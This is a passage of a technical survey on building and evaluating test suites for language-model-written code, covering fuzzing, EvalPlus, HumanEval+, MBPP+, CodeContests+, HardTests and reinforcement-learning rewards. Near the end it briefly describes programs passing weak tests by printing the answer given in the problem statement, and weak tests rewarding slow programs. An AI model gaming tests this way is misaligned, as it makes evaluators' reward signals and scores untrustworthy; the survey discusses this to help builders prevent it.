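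The relations can be wrong. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) calls their source the method's lasting weakness, because people usually guess them or extract them from examples. Optimisation problems are an exception, since many of their relations can be proved mathematically.

*Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that a language model wrote for a library that reads YAML, a format for settings files. The test assumed that adding spaces at the end of a file never changes its meaning. This is false for some blocks of text, so the fuzzer reported failures in correct code. A test suite based on this assumption would reject correct programs.

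### Fuzzing programs that language models wrote

Several recent studies have used these methods to look for errors in model-written code. *SAFuzz* (Yang, Inani and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write solutions to 96 problems from CSES, an online collection of programming problems. It used twelve prompts per problem, six of them designed to encourage mistakes. The official tests determined which of the resulting 1,152 programs were wrong.

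The researchers evaluated their methods on half of these programs, of which 336 were wrong and 240 correct. A language model wrote the code that generated inputs and checked for crashes, time-outs, signs of overflow and outputs that changed between runs. It had no reference solution to compare with.

| Method | Wrong programs found | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written by a language model | 48.6% | 69 minutes |
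| Fuzzing every program for the same time | 72.9% | 337 minutes |
| Fuzzing only programs that look risky | 67.3% | 141 minutes |
| Model-written tests, then fuzzing of risky programs | 79.5% | 148 minutes |

The combination worked best because the two methods catch different errors. Fuzzing without a reference solution can't detect an ordinary wrong answer, while the model-written tests missed time-outs and memory problems. Fuzzing every program also caused false alarms on about 43 of the 240 correct programs, judging by the reported accuracy.

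All 336 wrong programs counted as wrong because the official tests had rejected them, so this study can't show what those tests miss. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, come closer to showing it. They asked six language models to simplify or speed up correct programs from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS without changing what the programs do. The original program served as the oracle, and a fuzzer supplied 1,000 or 2,000 inputs for each pair of original and rewritten programs.

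Of the rewrites, 3,538 compiled and finished in time. The fuzzer found different behaviour in 933 of these, or 26%. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. All six models are now well behind the best, so newer models may do better.

The existing tests missed 202 of the 933 faulty rewrites:

| Collection | Tests per problem | Faulty rewrites | Share that passed the existing tests |
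|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 333 | 20.7% |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 194 | 21.6% |
| APPS | 21.2 | 406 | 22.4% |

If all the other rewrites passed too, about 7% of the accepted rewrites were wrong. APPS has seven times as many tests per problem as MBPP, but its tests missed a similar share of errors. The comparison isn't exact because APPS programs are more complex, but the extra tests didn't make up for the added complexity.

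The study relied on input constraints that a language model had inferred and people had checked. A newer tool, *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026), automates this step. A language model writes a generator that turns the fuzzer's bytes into inputs for a given problem. The tool tries the generator on 100 random byte sequences and sends it back for repair if it crashes or if the reference solution fails on any of the inputs. It then runs the reference and the other program on up to 1,000 different inputs, using the coverage of both to guide the search.

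The researchers tested DIFUZZI on 500 pairs of programs from five collections. When the second program was a mutant with one small error that the collection's own tests could detect, DIFUZZI always detected it. Among programs that people or a language model had written independently, it detected 92% of those that the collection's tests had shown to differ from the reference. It missed the other 8% even though its inputs covered, on average, 96% of the branches in the Python references and 99% in the Java ones.

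Only 8 of about 459,000 generated inputs made a reference solution fail. Dristi and Dwyer take this as a sign that the inputs were mostly legal, but a reference can also run normally on an illegal input. In the task-ordering problem from the previous section, one of the two correct programs prints an order even when the rules form a cycle. If that program were the reference, DIFUZZI would accept a generator that produces cycles and then report the other program as wrong. Builders who add DIFUZZI's inputs to a test suite should therefore run them through a validator first.

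## Mutating inputs that a language model proposes

Fuzzers that change raw bytes produce many illegal inputs, and random generators rarely produce the unusual structures that trigger some errors. EvalPlus, the tool that exposed the incorrect HumanEval program in the first section, addresses both problems. A language model proposes a few promising inputs for each task, and an ordinary program then makes hundreds of variations on them. Liu and colleagues created EvalPlus and used it to extend HumanEval's tests, calling the result HumanEval+.

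### From 30 inputs to 1,000

EvalPlus builds and uses the tests for a task as follows:

1. ChatGPT receives the reference solution, a few existing test inputs and an instruction to propose difficult or interesting new ones. Three such prompts produce about 30 inputs, called seeds.
2. EvalPlus discards the illegal seeds and puts the rest in a pool.
3. It picks an input from the pool at random and makes a small change. If the result is legal, it joins the pool, so later changes can build on it.
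4. It repeats step 3 to get 1,000 more inputs, within a budget of one hour.
5. It runs the program under test and the reference solution on the inputs and compares their outputs.

The language model helps most when legal inputs need a special structure. If a task accepts only palindromes, for example, a random string of ten letters is legal about once in 12 million attempts, but a model can write one. Asking the model for all 1,000 inputs would be slow and expensive, so EvalPlus makes most of them by input mutation.

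The change in step 3 depends on the type of data:

- A number goes up or down by 1.
- A true-or-false value becomes a random one, and Python's empty value, None, stays as it is.
- A string loses a piece, repeats a piece or has a piece replaced by a mutated version.
- A list loses an item, repeats an item, or has a mutated copy of an item inserted or put in place of the original. Tuples and sets follow the same rules.
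- A dictionary, which stores values under keys, loses an entry, gets a mutated value for one key or gains a mutated copy of an entry.

The rules can be nested, so a change to a list of strings may be a change to one of the strings. EvalPlus also reuses fragments of earlier inputs. This helps when, for example, a task accepts only the words for digits, because changing a letter would make the input invalid, but inserting "seven" from another input keeps it valid.

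Suppose ChatGPT proposes the list 3, −5, 2 for the largest-run problem, and the program under test is the one that starts its best total at zero. Each row below changes the list in the row above:

| Change | New input | Program's output | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (seed) | 3, −5, 2 | 3 | 3 |
| lower 2 by 1 | 3, −5, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| remove 3 | −5, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| remove 1 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| remove −5 | empty list | not run | none |

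The fourth input kills the program. The fifth is illegal. EvalPlus recognises illegal inputs using contracts, which are conditions at the start of the reference solution, such as `assert len(numbers) > 0`. It discards any input that violates a contract, so contracts act as validators. Liu and colleagues wrote contracts by hand for 83 of the 164 tasks.

Outputs must match exactly, except that decimal numbers may differ by 10^−6 unless HumanEval specifies another tolerance. For each test, a program may take four times as long as the reference solution or 200 milliseconds, whichever is longer.

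### Errors in HumanEval's reference solutions

The reference solution supplies the expected output for each test, so a wrong one does more harm as tests are added. Liu and colleagues therefore rewrote all of HumanEval's reference solutions and compared the new versions with the originals on generated inputs. They found defects in 18 of the originals, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow on inputs of reasonable size.

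Task 124 asks for a function that checks whether a date is valid. The original solution rejects a date if this condition is true:

```python
month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

The condition should apply only to April, June, September and November. But Python evaluates "and" before "or", so the condition means "(the month is one of these four and the day is below 1) or the day is above 30". The function therefore rejects the 31st of every month, including the valid date 12-31-1999. Putting brackets around `day < 1 or day > 30` fixes that line.

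HumanEval's tests include no valid date on the 31st, so they never revealed the error, and correct programs passed them. If EvalPlus had used the old solution to compute the expected output for 12-31-1999, the new test would have rejected every correct program.

### How the scores changed

HumanEval+ has an average of 764.1 tests per task. Liu and colleagues count an average of 9.6 in HumanEval, while *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced HumanEval, reports 7.7.

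Liu and colleagues tested 26 models, and nearly all of them scored lower with the added tests. These are the results for four of the strongest when each wrote one program per task:

| Model | Original tests | With added tests | Programs newly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 20 of 145 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 16 of 120 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 14 of 120 |
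| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 7 of 117 |

About one in seven of the GPT-4 programs that passed the original tests failed at least one added test. With 100 attempts per task, the added tests lowered ChatGPT's score only from 94.0% to 91.1%. ChatGPT could therefore write a program that passed the full suite for most tasks, but wrong programs often passed the original tests too.

The added tests also changed some rankings. Phind-CodeLlama moved from three tasks behind ChatGPT to six ahead, and WizardCoder-CodeLlama moved from a tie with ChatGPT to two ahead. These changes show that weak tests can affect a ranking, but not that either model is better than ChatGPT. CRUXEval's *Eval-Arena*, a project that compared thousands of pairs of models in 2024, found no statistically significant difference on HumanEval+ between models less than 6.7 percentage points (11 tasks) apart.

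### Choosing a few tests from hundreds

Running all the tests takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues sampled most models 200 times per task at each of four settings, which gives 131,200 programs per model. Running each program on 764 tests requires about 100 million executions.

Many of the tests reveal the same errors, so a smaller suite may do nearly as well. Choosing one is a set-cover problem. The builder lists everything the full suite achieves, such as the wrong programs it kills, and looks for the fewest tests that together achieve all of it. Suppose three tests kill six wrong programs between them:

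| Test | Wrong programs it kills |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 5 |
| C | 3, 4, 6 |

Finding the smallest set can take too long when there are many tests, so EvalPlus uses a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the test that covers the most remaining items. Here it picks A, then adds B to kill program 5 and C to kill program 6. Together these tests kill every program in the list, though B and C alone would have been enough.

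Liu and colleagues compared three goals for a reduced test suite: running the same branches of the reference solution as the full suite, catching the same program mutants, and catching the same wrong programs written by other language models. When they evaluated GPT-4, they left its programs out of the selection, so the tests had to catch its mistakes without having been chosen to do so. Each reduced suite also kept HumanEval's original tests.

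| Suite | Tests per task | GPT-4's score | Share of the 20 wrong programs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests only | 9.6 | 88.4% | none |
| Tests kept for branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% | 4 |
| Tests kept for program mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% | 9 |
| Tests kept for other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% | 16 |
| Tests kept for all three goals | 16.1 | 78.0% | 17 |
| Full suite | 764.1 | 76.2% | 20 |

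Tests selected for branch coverage caught only a fifth of the errors, which fits the evidence in the second section that coverage is a weak guide. Selecting tests with program mutants caught more than twice as many errors with almost the same number of tests. Selecting them with other models' wrong programs worked best by far, although EvalPlus also kept more tests that way. Builders who have a collection of wrong programs should therefore use it to choose tests. Without one, they will probably do better with mutants than with coverage.

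Liu and colleagues released a suite reduced for all three goals as HumanEval+ Mini. In their experiment, reduction worked less well for strong models. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both scored 1.8 points higher on the reduced suite than on the full one, while the other 17 models gained at most 0.6. Some of the stronger models' mistakes may not have appeared in the weaker models' programs. The reduced suite is convenient for quick checks during development, but the full suite is safer for evaluating a model stronger than those used to choose the tests.

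### What small mutations seldom reach

Mutated inputs stay close to their seeds. If the pool starts with 30 seeds and gains 1,000 inputs, each made by changing a random member of the pool once, the average input ends up about 3.5 changes from a seed (1/31 + 1/32 + … + 1/1030). Even with five changes at a time, the average would be below 20. The list rules add one item at a time and the number rule adds or subtracts 1, so a list of ten numbers won't grow to 200,000 and a 5 won't become 10^9. A seed can contain a large number, but a language model can't practically write out a list of 200,000 numbers.

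Small changes also tend to break structured inputs. Of the five ways to delete one letter from the palindrome "abcba", only deleting the "c" leaves a palindrome. EvalPlus can use a contract to discard the other four results, but not to find more valid inputs.

These limits matter little for most HumanEval tasks, which are short exercises without large inputs, but they would leave gaps in a suite for a contest problem. Small inputs rarely expose slow programs. If the reference solution takes 1 millisecond on a test, another program can take 200 times as long and still pass. The EvalPlus team later built a separate dataset, EvalPerf, to measure efficiency. It has 118 tasks with inputs generated to require heavy computation, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of evalplus*, a copy of the project's release notes.

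Suites built with model-generated inputs can also miss many errors on harder problems. LiveCodeBench uses language models to help generate its tests. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* took model-written programs that had passed these tests and submitted them to LeetCode, which found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

Because contracts remove illegal inputs, HumanEval+ can't test whether a program handles bad input sensibly, which matters in ordinary software. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) studies missing input checks and similar omissions using tasks written for the paper. It reports that standard algorithmic benchmarks rarely contain such errors, and that an experiment with HumanEval+ confirmed this.

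### HumanEval+ and MBPP+ in 2026

EvalPlus later extended MBPP in the same way to create MBPP+. It started from MBPP's hand-checked subset of 427 problems, removed additional badly formed problems, and raised the average number of tests per problem from 3.1 to 108.5. The current version of MBPP+ has 378 problems.

Researchers still use both suites, mostly to measure the effect of a change in training or prompting. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a study of how to pretrain language models, includes EvalPlus among its benchmarks. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use both suites, along with the harder LiveCodeBench, to test training methods. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses HumanEval+ to measure how the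 wording of a prompt affects the code.

The tasks have become easy for current models. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, write two solutions to each of 540 tasks from the two suites. The model could see the original tests but not the added ones. Of the 1,080 programs, 60 failed the original tests, 110 passed the original tests but failed an added test, and 910 passed everything.

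Thus 11% of the programs that had passed the original tests failed the added ones, but many of these programs may not be wrong. Two language models rated the 110 failures, and in 68 cases both found that the problem description doesn't determine the output that the added tests expect. If the ratings are correct, the added tests exposed clear errors in only about 4% of the programs that had passed. The ratings are weak evidence, since no person checked them and one of the two models had also run the study. However, another paper had independently listed 12 MBPP tasks as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and 11 of those tasks produced some of these failures.

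*Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering* (2025) presents HumanEvalNext, a revision of HumanEval meant to restore some of the benchmark's difficulty. Ten models scored on average 19.94% lower on it than on HumanEval+. The revision corrected errors and added tests but also made the tasks harder, so we can't tell from the drop how many wrong programs HumanEval+ accepts.

### Errors in the extended suites

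The release notes list corrections to 19 of HumanEval+'s 164 tasks, mostly to contracts, test inputs and reference solutions. The release that introduced MBPP+ changed 12 of them. It came after the original paper, so the scores in that paper could be off by a few tasks.

Contracts seem to have caused the most trouble. In a snapshot of the project's issue tracker, Ecosyste.ms' *evalplus* shows 13 reports labelled "program contract", two labelled "oracle" and one labelled "incorrect groundtruth".

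HumanEval's task 32, which asks for a point where a polynomial equals zero, needed repeated repairs. One release removed extreme inputs, the next corrected the contract and a third corrected the oracle. Dong still excluded the task in 2026 because, in that study's setup, the reference solution failed the task's own tests. MBPP's task 590 had the same problem.

MBPP+ has had more serious errors. In April 2024 its maintainers removed 21 broken tasks and, in an EvalPlus announcement, told users to expect scores to rise by about 4 percentage points. Scores would rise by roughly that much if models had failed all 21 tasks. For example, a model that solved 299 of the original 399 tasks would go from 74.9% to 79.1%.

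The Eval-Arena project then looked for errors by finding tasks on which better models tended to do worse than weaker ones, a method other suite builders can copy. According to the project's own description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, seven of the ten most suspicious MBPP tasks were faulty. One had a wrong reference answer, three had examples that contradicted the instructions, and three were underspecified. EvalPlus's maintainers corrected the reference solutions for three of these tasks in June 2024.

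More errors probably remained. In Eval-Arena's 2024 data, about 36 of the MBPP+ tasks (9.5%) weren't solved by any model, compared with about 9 (2.4%) when only the original tests counted. MBPP's problems are meant for beginners, so the additional 27 were probably not all too hard. Some of the added tests may have required behaviour that the descriptions didn't mention.

Because of these corrections, scores from different versions aren't directly comparable, so a paper should state which version it used. The notes on the official EvalPlus leaderboard are inconsistent, because they list the version of MBPP+ that has 378 tasks but give the number of tasks as 399.

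## Having a language model write the generators

EvalPlus's small mutations suit short exercises but seldom produce large inputs. For contest problems, many test-suite builders instead have a language model write a generator, a program that prints a test input each time it runs.

### Why builders ask for a program

A generator can print inputs that are too long for a model to write out, such as Wang and colleagues' example of a graph with a million vertices. Models that write tests directly tend to keep them tiny. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes an AtCoder problem about a cafeteria with up to 100,000 main dishes and 100,000 side dishes. The task is to find the most expensive pair of a main and a side, given that the cafeteria doesn't serve certain pairs. A model wrote out 16 tests, none with more than five dishes of either kind. A program that tries every pair passes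 all 16, although at full size it would have to try 10^10 pairs.

A program can also produce inputs with an exact structure. In another problem, the input is a list of up to 100,000 stick lengths from 1 to 10^9, and the statement guarantees that the sticks can't form a polygon, which means the longest is at least as long as all the others together. A list of 100,000 random lengths never satisfies this, because the others add up to about 5 × 10^13. The generator has to pick the longest stick first, then pick a total no greater than its length and split that total among the other sticks. The instructions that He and colleagues give the model include this example.

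Generators also make tests repeatable. A seed is a number that fixes all of a program's random choices, so running the same command with the same seed prints the same input. A builder can store the command instead of a large file and change the seed to get more inputs. Wang and colleagues require generators to use the random-number functions in testlib, the Codeforces library, which give the same results on every platform.

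A generator produces only test inputs. *rStar-Coder* (2025) produces the expected outputs in a separate step, because they are hard to get right when a problem comes without a correct solution.

### A generator with three modes

In an AtCoder problem that He and colleagues use as an example, up to 100,000 squares stand in a row, with heights from 1 to 10^9. Starting on any square, a player can keep moving right as long as the next square is no higher. The task is to find the largest possible number of moves. A generator for it can be short:

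```python
import random, sys

mode, n, seed = sys.argv[1], int(sys.argv[2]), int(sys.argv[3])
random.seed(seed)
highest = 10**9

if mode == "random":
    heights = [random.randint(1, highest) for _ in range(n)]
elif mode == "boundary":              # only the two extreme heights
    heights = [random.choice([1, highest]) for _ in range(n)]
else:                                 # worst case: downhill all the way
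    heights = [highest - i for i in range(n)]

print(n)
print(*heights)
```

Three commands give three quite different tests:

| Arguments | Input | A wrong program it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| random 100000 1 | 100,000 random heights | compares every pair of squares |
| boundary 10 1 | ten heights, each 1 or 10^9 | won't move between equal heights |
| worst 100000 1 | each height one below the last | walks as far as possible from every square |

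The program in the last row is correct but slow. On random heights, each walk soon meets a higher square, so the program makes only about 1.7 comparisons per starting square, or 172,000 in total. On the downhill input, it makes 5 billion. He et al. found a program of this kind, written by the model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, that passed both TACO's tests and their own random tests, but a downhill input showed that it was slow.

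The boundary mode matters because only about one in 10,000 random inputs of 100,000 heights contains two equal neighbours. With ten heights that are each 1 or 10^9, the program that won't move between equal heights fails 99.5% of the time. In both cases, whoever writes the generator has to think of the mistake first.

### CodeContests+ and its validators

Wang and colleagues built CodeContests+ with several agents, which here are language models that write programs and revise them after seeing error messages:

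1. The generator agent lists the problem's constraints, predicts likely mistakes and writes a generator, along with about 20 commands for running it.
2. The validator agent writes a validator. If it rejects a sample input from the problem statement, the agent has to repair it.
3. The validator checks every generated input. The generator agent receives the reasons for any rejection and revises its program until all the inputs pass.
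4. A reference solution computes the outputs.
5. A checker agent selects a ready-made checker or, if the problem has several right answers, writes one. The checker must accept the sample output.

The researchers also ran their validators on the 1.18 million generated tests in the original CodeContests. Only 67.1% passed, so about a third of those tests were apparently illegal. All the tests in CodeContests+ pass, but the system used these same validators to make them. The sample inputs can reveal a validator that is too strict, but no step detects a constraint that the agent overlooked.

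One validator printed in the paper has such a gap. It is for a problem about colouring a map where, according to the problem statement, no two countries overlap. The validator checks for borders that cross and for corners of one country strictly inside another. Two identical squares have neither, so it would accept a map with one country exactly on top of another.

Wang and colleagues measured the suites by running 1.72 million human-written programs on 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 of these problems, the original CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs, which the researchers attribute to illegal inputs and missing checkers. The largest version of CodeContests+ had almost twice as many problems as the original where the tests accepted at least 90% of correct programs and rejected at least 90% of incorrect ones. Even the smallest version, with a quarter as many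 tests as the original, had over 80% more such problems.

*CodeContests-O* measured the same suites and got a different picture:

| Suite | Tests per problem | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 96 | 85.2% | 81.5% |
| CodeContests+, smallest | 25 | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| CodeContests+, largest | 97 | 83.8% | 89.4% |

Here CodeContests+ is better at rejecting wrong programs but no better at accepting correct ones. The 85.2% also conflicts with Wang and colleagues' count, because if 4,000 of 10,166 problems have a true positive rate of at most 10%, the average can't exceed 65%. *AutoCode*, discussed in an earlier section, reports 54% for CodeContests and 68% for CodeContests+.

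Checkers probably explain much of the disagreement. Without one, a suite for a problem with several right answers rejects nearly every program, which lowers the true positive rate and raises the true negative rate. *CodeContests-O* reports that adding checkers raised the true positive rate and lowered the true negative rate of the suites it tested. A builder who uses the original CodeContests can therefore gain a lot from adding checkers alone.

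### HardTests and its four kinds of input

He and colleagues collected 47,136 problems from 13 online judges for their dataset, HardTests. After removing those without a correct program or with an unsuitable format, they tried to generate tests for about 32,500 and succeeded for 26,600. OpenAI's GPT-4o did the writing, at an average cost of $0.23 per problem. The suites average 39 tests and combine these kinds of input:

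- Direct inputs: the model writes out ten short ones, similar to the samples.
- Random inputs: the model writes a generator that respects the ranges and constraints, and the system runs it 20 times.
- Inputs sorted by answer: if the output falls into categories such as yes and no, the model writes a generator for each category. These replace the random inputs, which might nearly all have the answer no.
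- Hacking inputs: the model describes several flawed programs, works out when each would fail and writes a generator for each situation.

A validator removes illegal inputs. The system then runs up to eight human-written solutions and looks for two that agree on more than 90% of the inputs. It keeps the inputs on which they agree. About a quarter of the problems also need a special checker.

One of the paper's examples shows how these kinds of input complement each other. Given two numbers, n and m, a program must print how many multiplications by 2 or 3 turn n into m, or −1 if this is impossible. The model's generator for the −1 category always picks an m that isn't divisible by n. Suppose a program checks divisibility and counts the factors of 2 and 3 in m/n, but doesn't check for other factors. It prints 0 instead of −1 for n = 1 and m = 5, yet passes every input from that generator and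 all ten direct inputs.

A hacking generator catches the forgotten check by luck. It targets programs that slowly try every sequence of multiplications, so it picks n from 1 to 5 and a random m above 4 × 10^8. In nearly half of these inputs, m is divisible by n, and other factors almost always remain. Ten runs therefore expose the forgotten check with probability 99.8%.

The paper measures suites by recall, which is the true positive rate, and precision, which is the share of accepted programs that are correct. Precision therefore depends on the programs as well as the tests. The suite from the first section accepts 95% of correct programs and 15% of wrong ones. If 200 of 500 programs are correct, its precision is 81%. If only 20 of the 500 are correct, it accepts 19 correct programs and 72 wrong ones, and its precision falls to 21%.

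The table gives the average precision for programs from three sources:

| Tests | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0% | 87.8% | 81.5% |
| CodeContests | 51.6% | 84.7% | 77.9% |
| HardTests, direct inputs only | 42.4% | 80.9% | 62.7% |
| HardTests, without hacking inputs | 64.7% | 91.2% | 76.8% |
| HardTests, complete | 79.2% | 93.2% | 79.1% |

Inputs that a model writes out directly are clearly the weakest, which supports asking for generators. Adding the other kinds lowered recall by only about one percentage point. Hacking inputs helped most with the weakest model's programs. They are good at exposing programs that are too slow, which made up 30.0% of the wrong programs by the language models tested, compared with 14.9% of those by people.

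He and colleagues report that HardTests improves on the two older suites by an average of 11.2 percentage points in precision and 11.0 in recall. The gains are 8.2 and 15.6 points over TACO, and 14.3 and 6.4 over CodeContests. On human-written programs, TACO has slightly higher precision than HardTests, but it wrongly rejects 19% of the correct ones.

The largest gains are on hard problems. For the 7B model's programs at the highest difficulty levels, HardTests has a precision of 55.9%, compared with 17.8% for TACO and 10.8% for CodeContests. The model rarely solves such problems, so even with HardTests, 44% of the accepted programs are wrong.

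He and colleagues report that HardTests accepts 93% of correct human-written programs, but other researchers have found lower acceptance rates for correct programs. *CodeContests-O* measured 68% and *AutoCode* 74%. The studies used different problems and may have used different releases of HardTests. Time limits could also contribute to the difference. He and colleagues describe a test close to the maximum size that rejected a correct program because the time limit was too tight for their machine.

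Ordinary testing tools did worse than HardTests in small comparisons. On 53 programs, inputs from the fuzzer AFL++ had a recall of 30%, compared with 87% for HardTests, because many of the AFL++ inputs were illegal. For a program that computes greatest common divisors, a tool that chose inputs for coverage picked numbers that the program finished in a few steps. HardTests picked consecutive Fibonacci numbers, which make the program's method take as many steps as possible.

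### How reliably models write generators

In *Can LLMs Generate Reliable Test Case Generators?*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on TCGBench, a benchmark with two tasks and 208 problems that OpenAI's o1-mini could already solve.

In one, the model writes a generator from the problem statement alone. The researchers fix quantities such as the length of the list at their maximum, because a model could otherwise succeed by printing only tiny inputs. They run the generator ten times and count it as valid if at least five correct programs finish and agree on every input. Most models wrote a valid generator on more than 70% of first attempts.

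Asking a model for several generators makes it more likely that at least one is valid. If seven of a model's ten generators for a problem are valid, one picked at random is valid 70% of the time, but three picked at random include at least one valid generator 99% of the time. With five or more attempts, OpenAI's o1 did better than the human volunteers. The builder still needs a validator, or several correct programs, to tell which attempt succeeded.

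In the other task, the model also sees a wrong program and has to write a generator whose tests make that program fail. Most models succeeded on fewer than 60% of first attempts, well behind the volunteers. The volunteers were students with at least three years of contest experience, and they had 15 minutes per program. The official tests had already rejected all these programs, so programs that pass a whole suite should be harder to break.

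One program in the benchmark, which counts how often given patterns occur in a text, sets up one of its tables incorrectly. It fails when short patterns begin or end longer ones, as with a, ab and cab, and the text repeats them with overlaps. Random patterns are seldom related this way. The models did considerably better when given human experts' explanations of the errors, so finding the error seems to be a large part of the difficulty.

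The models in this study are now far behind the best, and stronger models seem to write better generators. On the hardest problems in a set of 500 from AtCoder, the precision of HardTests' method rose from 84% with GPT-4o to 93% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

### Revising a generator after running its tests

A language model can use errors from running the tests to revise its generator. In *Klear-CodeTest*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated 80 regular inputs and 20 edge cases for each problem and ran two correct programs on them. They kept an input only if both programs gave the same output. If a program ran out of time or memory, or the outputs differed, the model received the error and revised its generator. Two rounds of revision were enough for about 80% of the problems. The finished dataset has 27,965 problems with an average of 86 tests each.

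Instead of using a validator, this method checks whether two programs agree, but they can also agree on an illegal input. Fu and colleagues report a true positive rate of 91.4% and a true negative rate of 87.8%, compared with 89.1% and 84.3% for the generated tests in CodeContests. But they counted a program as correct only if it passed all the tests, including their own. By that definition the true positive rate should be 100%, so it's unclear what these figures measure.

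*CodeContests-O* gives the model more information. It runs each suite on programs known to be correct or wrong, then shows the model which correct programs the suite rejected and which wrong ones it accepted. The model then changes the faulty parts of the generator and replaces weak commands. This repeats for at most three rounds, stopping early if the true positive rate reaches 95% and the true negative rate reaches 90%.

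| Version | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| After one round | 89.2% | 89.6% |
| After three rounds | 89.4% | 90.9% |

The final suites average only 40 tests, but both rates are higher than those of the largest CodeContests+ suites. The first version, which GPT-5 wrote without feedback, already matched those suites' rate on wrong programs. As with AetherCode, the rates were measured on the same programs used to develop the tests, so they may be lower on new programs.

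Other systems focus on generating legal inputs. LogiCase describes them with a grammar, a set of rules from which a program can build inputs. For the largest-run problem, a rule could define an input as a number n followed by n numbers. Themis, which Xie and colleagues cite alongside LogiCase, accounts for a problem's constraints when creating tests for training.

### Common mistakes in generators

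Many generators break the constraints. In HardTests' problem about multiplying by 2 and 3, m may be at most 5 × 10^8. The model's generator for solvable cases multiplies up to 20 times and stops when m exceeds that limit, but it still prints that m, so most of its inputs are illegal. The mistake probably does little harm here, because m stays below 1.5 × 10^9 and still fits in a 32-bit integer. In a problem where programs allocate an array of size m, the same mistake could make correct programs crash.

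Other generators need too much memory or time. For the cafeteria problem, one generator lists every possible pair of dishes before choosing which to forbid. The model limited it to 100 dishes of each kind "for practicality", since a full-sized list would have 10 billion pairs. A second generator draws pairs one at a time until it has 100,000 different ones, which works at full size. He and colleagues also tell the model not to write generators that keep drawing random inputs until one is legal. For the stick problem, that loop would never end.

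The worst-case mode in the generator above ignores the seed, so running it with ten seeds gives ten identical inputs and wastes nine tests. HardTests' hacking generators for the same problem have this flaw too. The three functions produce downhill, uphill and alternating heights without using random numbers, so running each ten times produces 30 inputs, of which only three are distinct.

Some systems try to prevent this in their instructions. *Solvita* tells the model not to print one fixed test and asks for several kinds of structure. *X-Coder* requires tests with at least five different features. A builder can also delete identical inputs and check that changing the seed changes something relevant.

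Checkers written by a model often fail too. Fu and colleagues had a model write checkers for 700 problems that needed one, and counted a checker as valid if it passed more than 95% of 100 tests. Only 334 were valid at first. After the model reviewed its own work, the number rose to 426, leaving 39% of the problems without a valid checker.

### What better tests do in training

Researchers build many of these suites to train language models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several programs for each problem, the tests determine each program's reward, and training makes the better-rewarded programs more likely. Wang and colleagues give a reward of +1 for passing every test and −1 otherwise. The training method then compares each program with the others in its group:

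advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

A program with a positive advantage becomes more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes eight programs for the problem about moving across squares. Two are correct, three are too slow and three give wrong answers. A weak suite with only small inputs accepts the slow ones, and a strong suite rejects them:

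| Programs | Advantage with weak tests | Advantage with strong tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct | +0.77 | +1.73 |
| Three too slow | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| Three with wrong answers | −1.29 | −0.58 |

With the weak tests, the model learns to write slow programs as readily as correct ones, and the correct ones get less than half the advantage they should. Wrongly rejecting correct programs also hurts training. If an illegal test makes all eight programs fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem.

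A program can pass very weak tests without attempting the problem. If a problem's only test also appears in its statement, a program can pass by printing the answer given there. Fu and colleagues removed such problems to prevent models from exploiting the test.

Several experiments trained the same model with different tests and measured the share of LiveCodeBench problems it then solved on a single attempt:

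| New tests | Model | Before training | With older tests | With new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardTests | Qwen3-4B | 38.5% | 37.0% (TACO) | 39.4% |
| Klear-CodeTest | Qwen3-4B | 54.1% | 57.3% (TACO) | 59.1% |
| CodeContests-O | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.1% | 29.6% (CodeContests+) | 34.6% |

The rows aren't comparable with each other because the experiments used different parts of LiveCodeBench and different training methods. In each row the new tests gave the better result, but some of the differences are small.

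The HardTests experiment used about 5,000 training problems and only 105 evaluation problems, so its gain of 0.9 percentage points over the untrained model amounts to one problem. The difference was clearer when the model had ten attempts at each problem. It solved 59 before training, 60 after training with TACO's tests and 68 after training with HardTests. In the Klear-CodeTest experiment, the researchers selected 3,000 training problems separately for each set of tests, so some of the difference in results may come from the problems rather than the tests.

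Wang and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, once with the original CodeContests tests and once with CodeContests+. With the new tests, it scored 96.5% instead of 95.8% on easy problems, 81.2% instead of 78.6% on medium ones and 34.0% instead of 32.9% on hard ones. They used only the part of CodeContests+ in which both rates were at least 90%, so the gain may be smaller with the full dataset.

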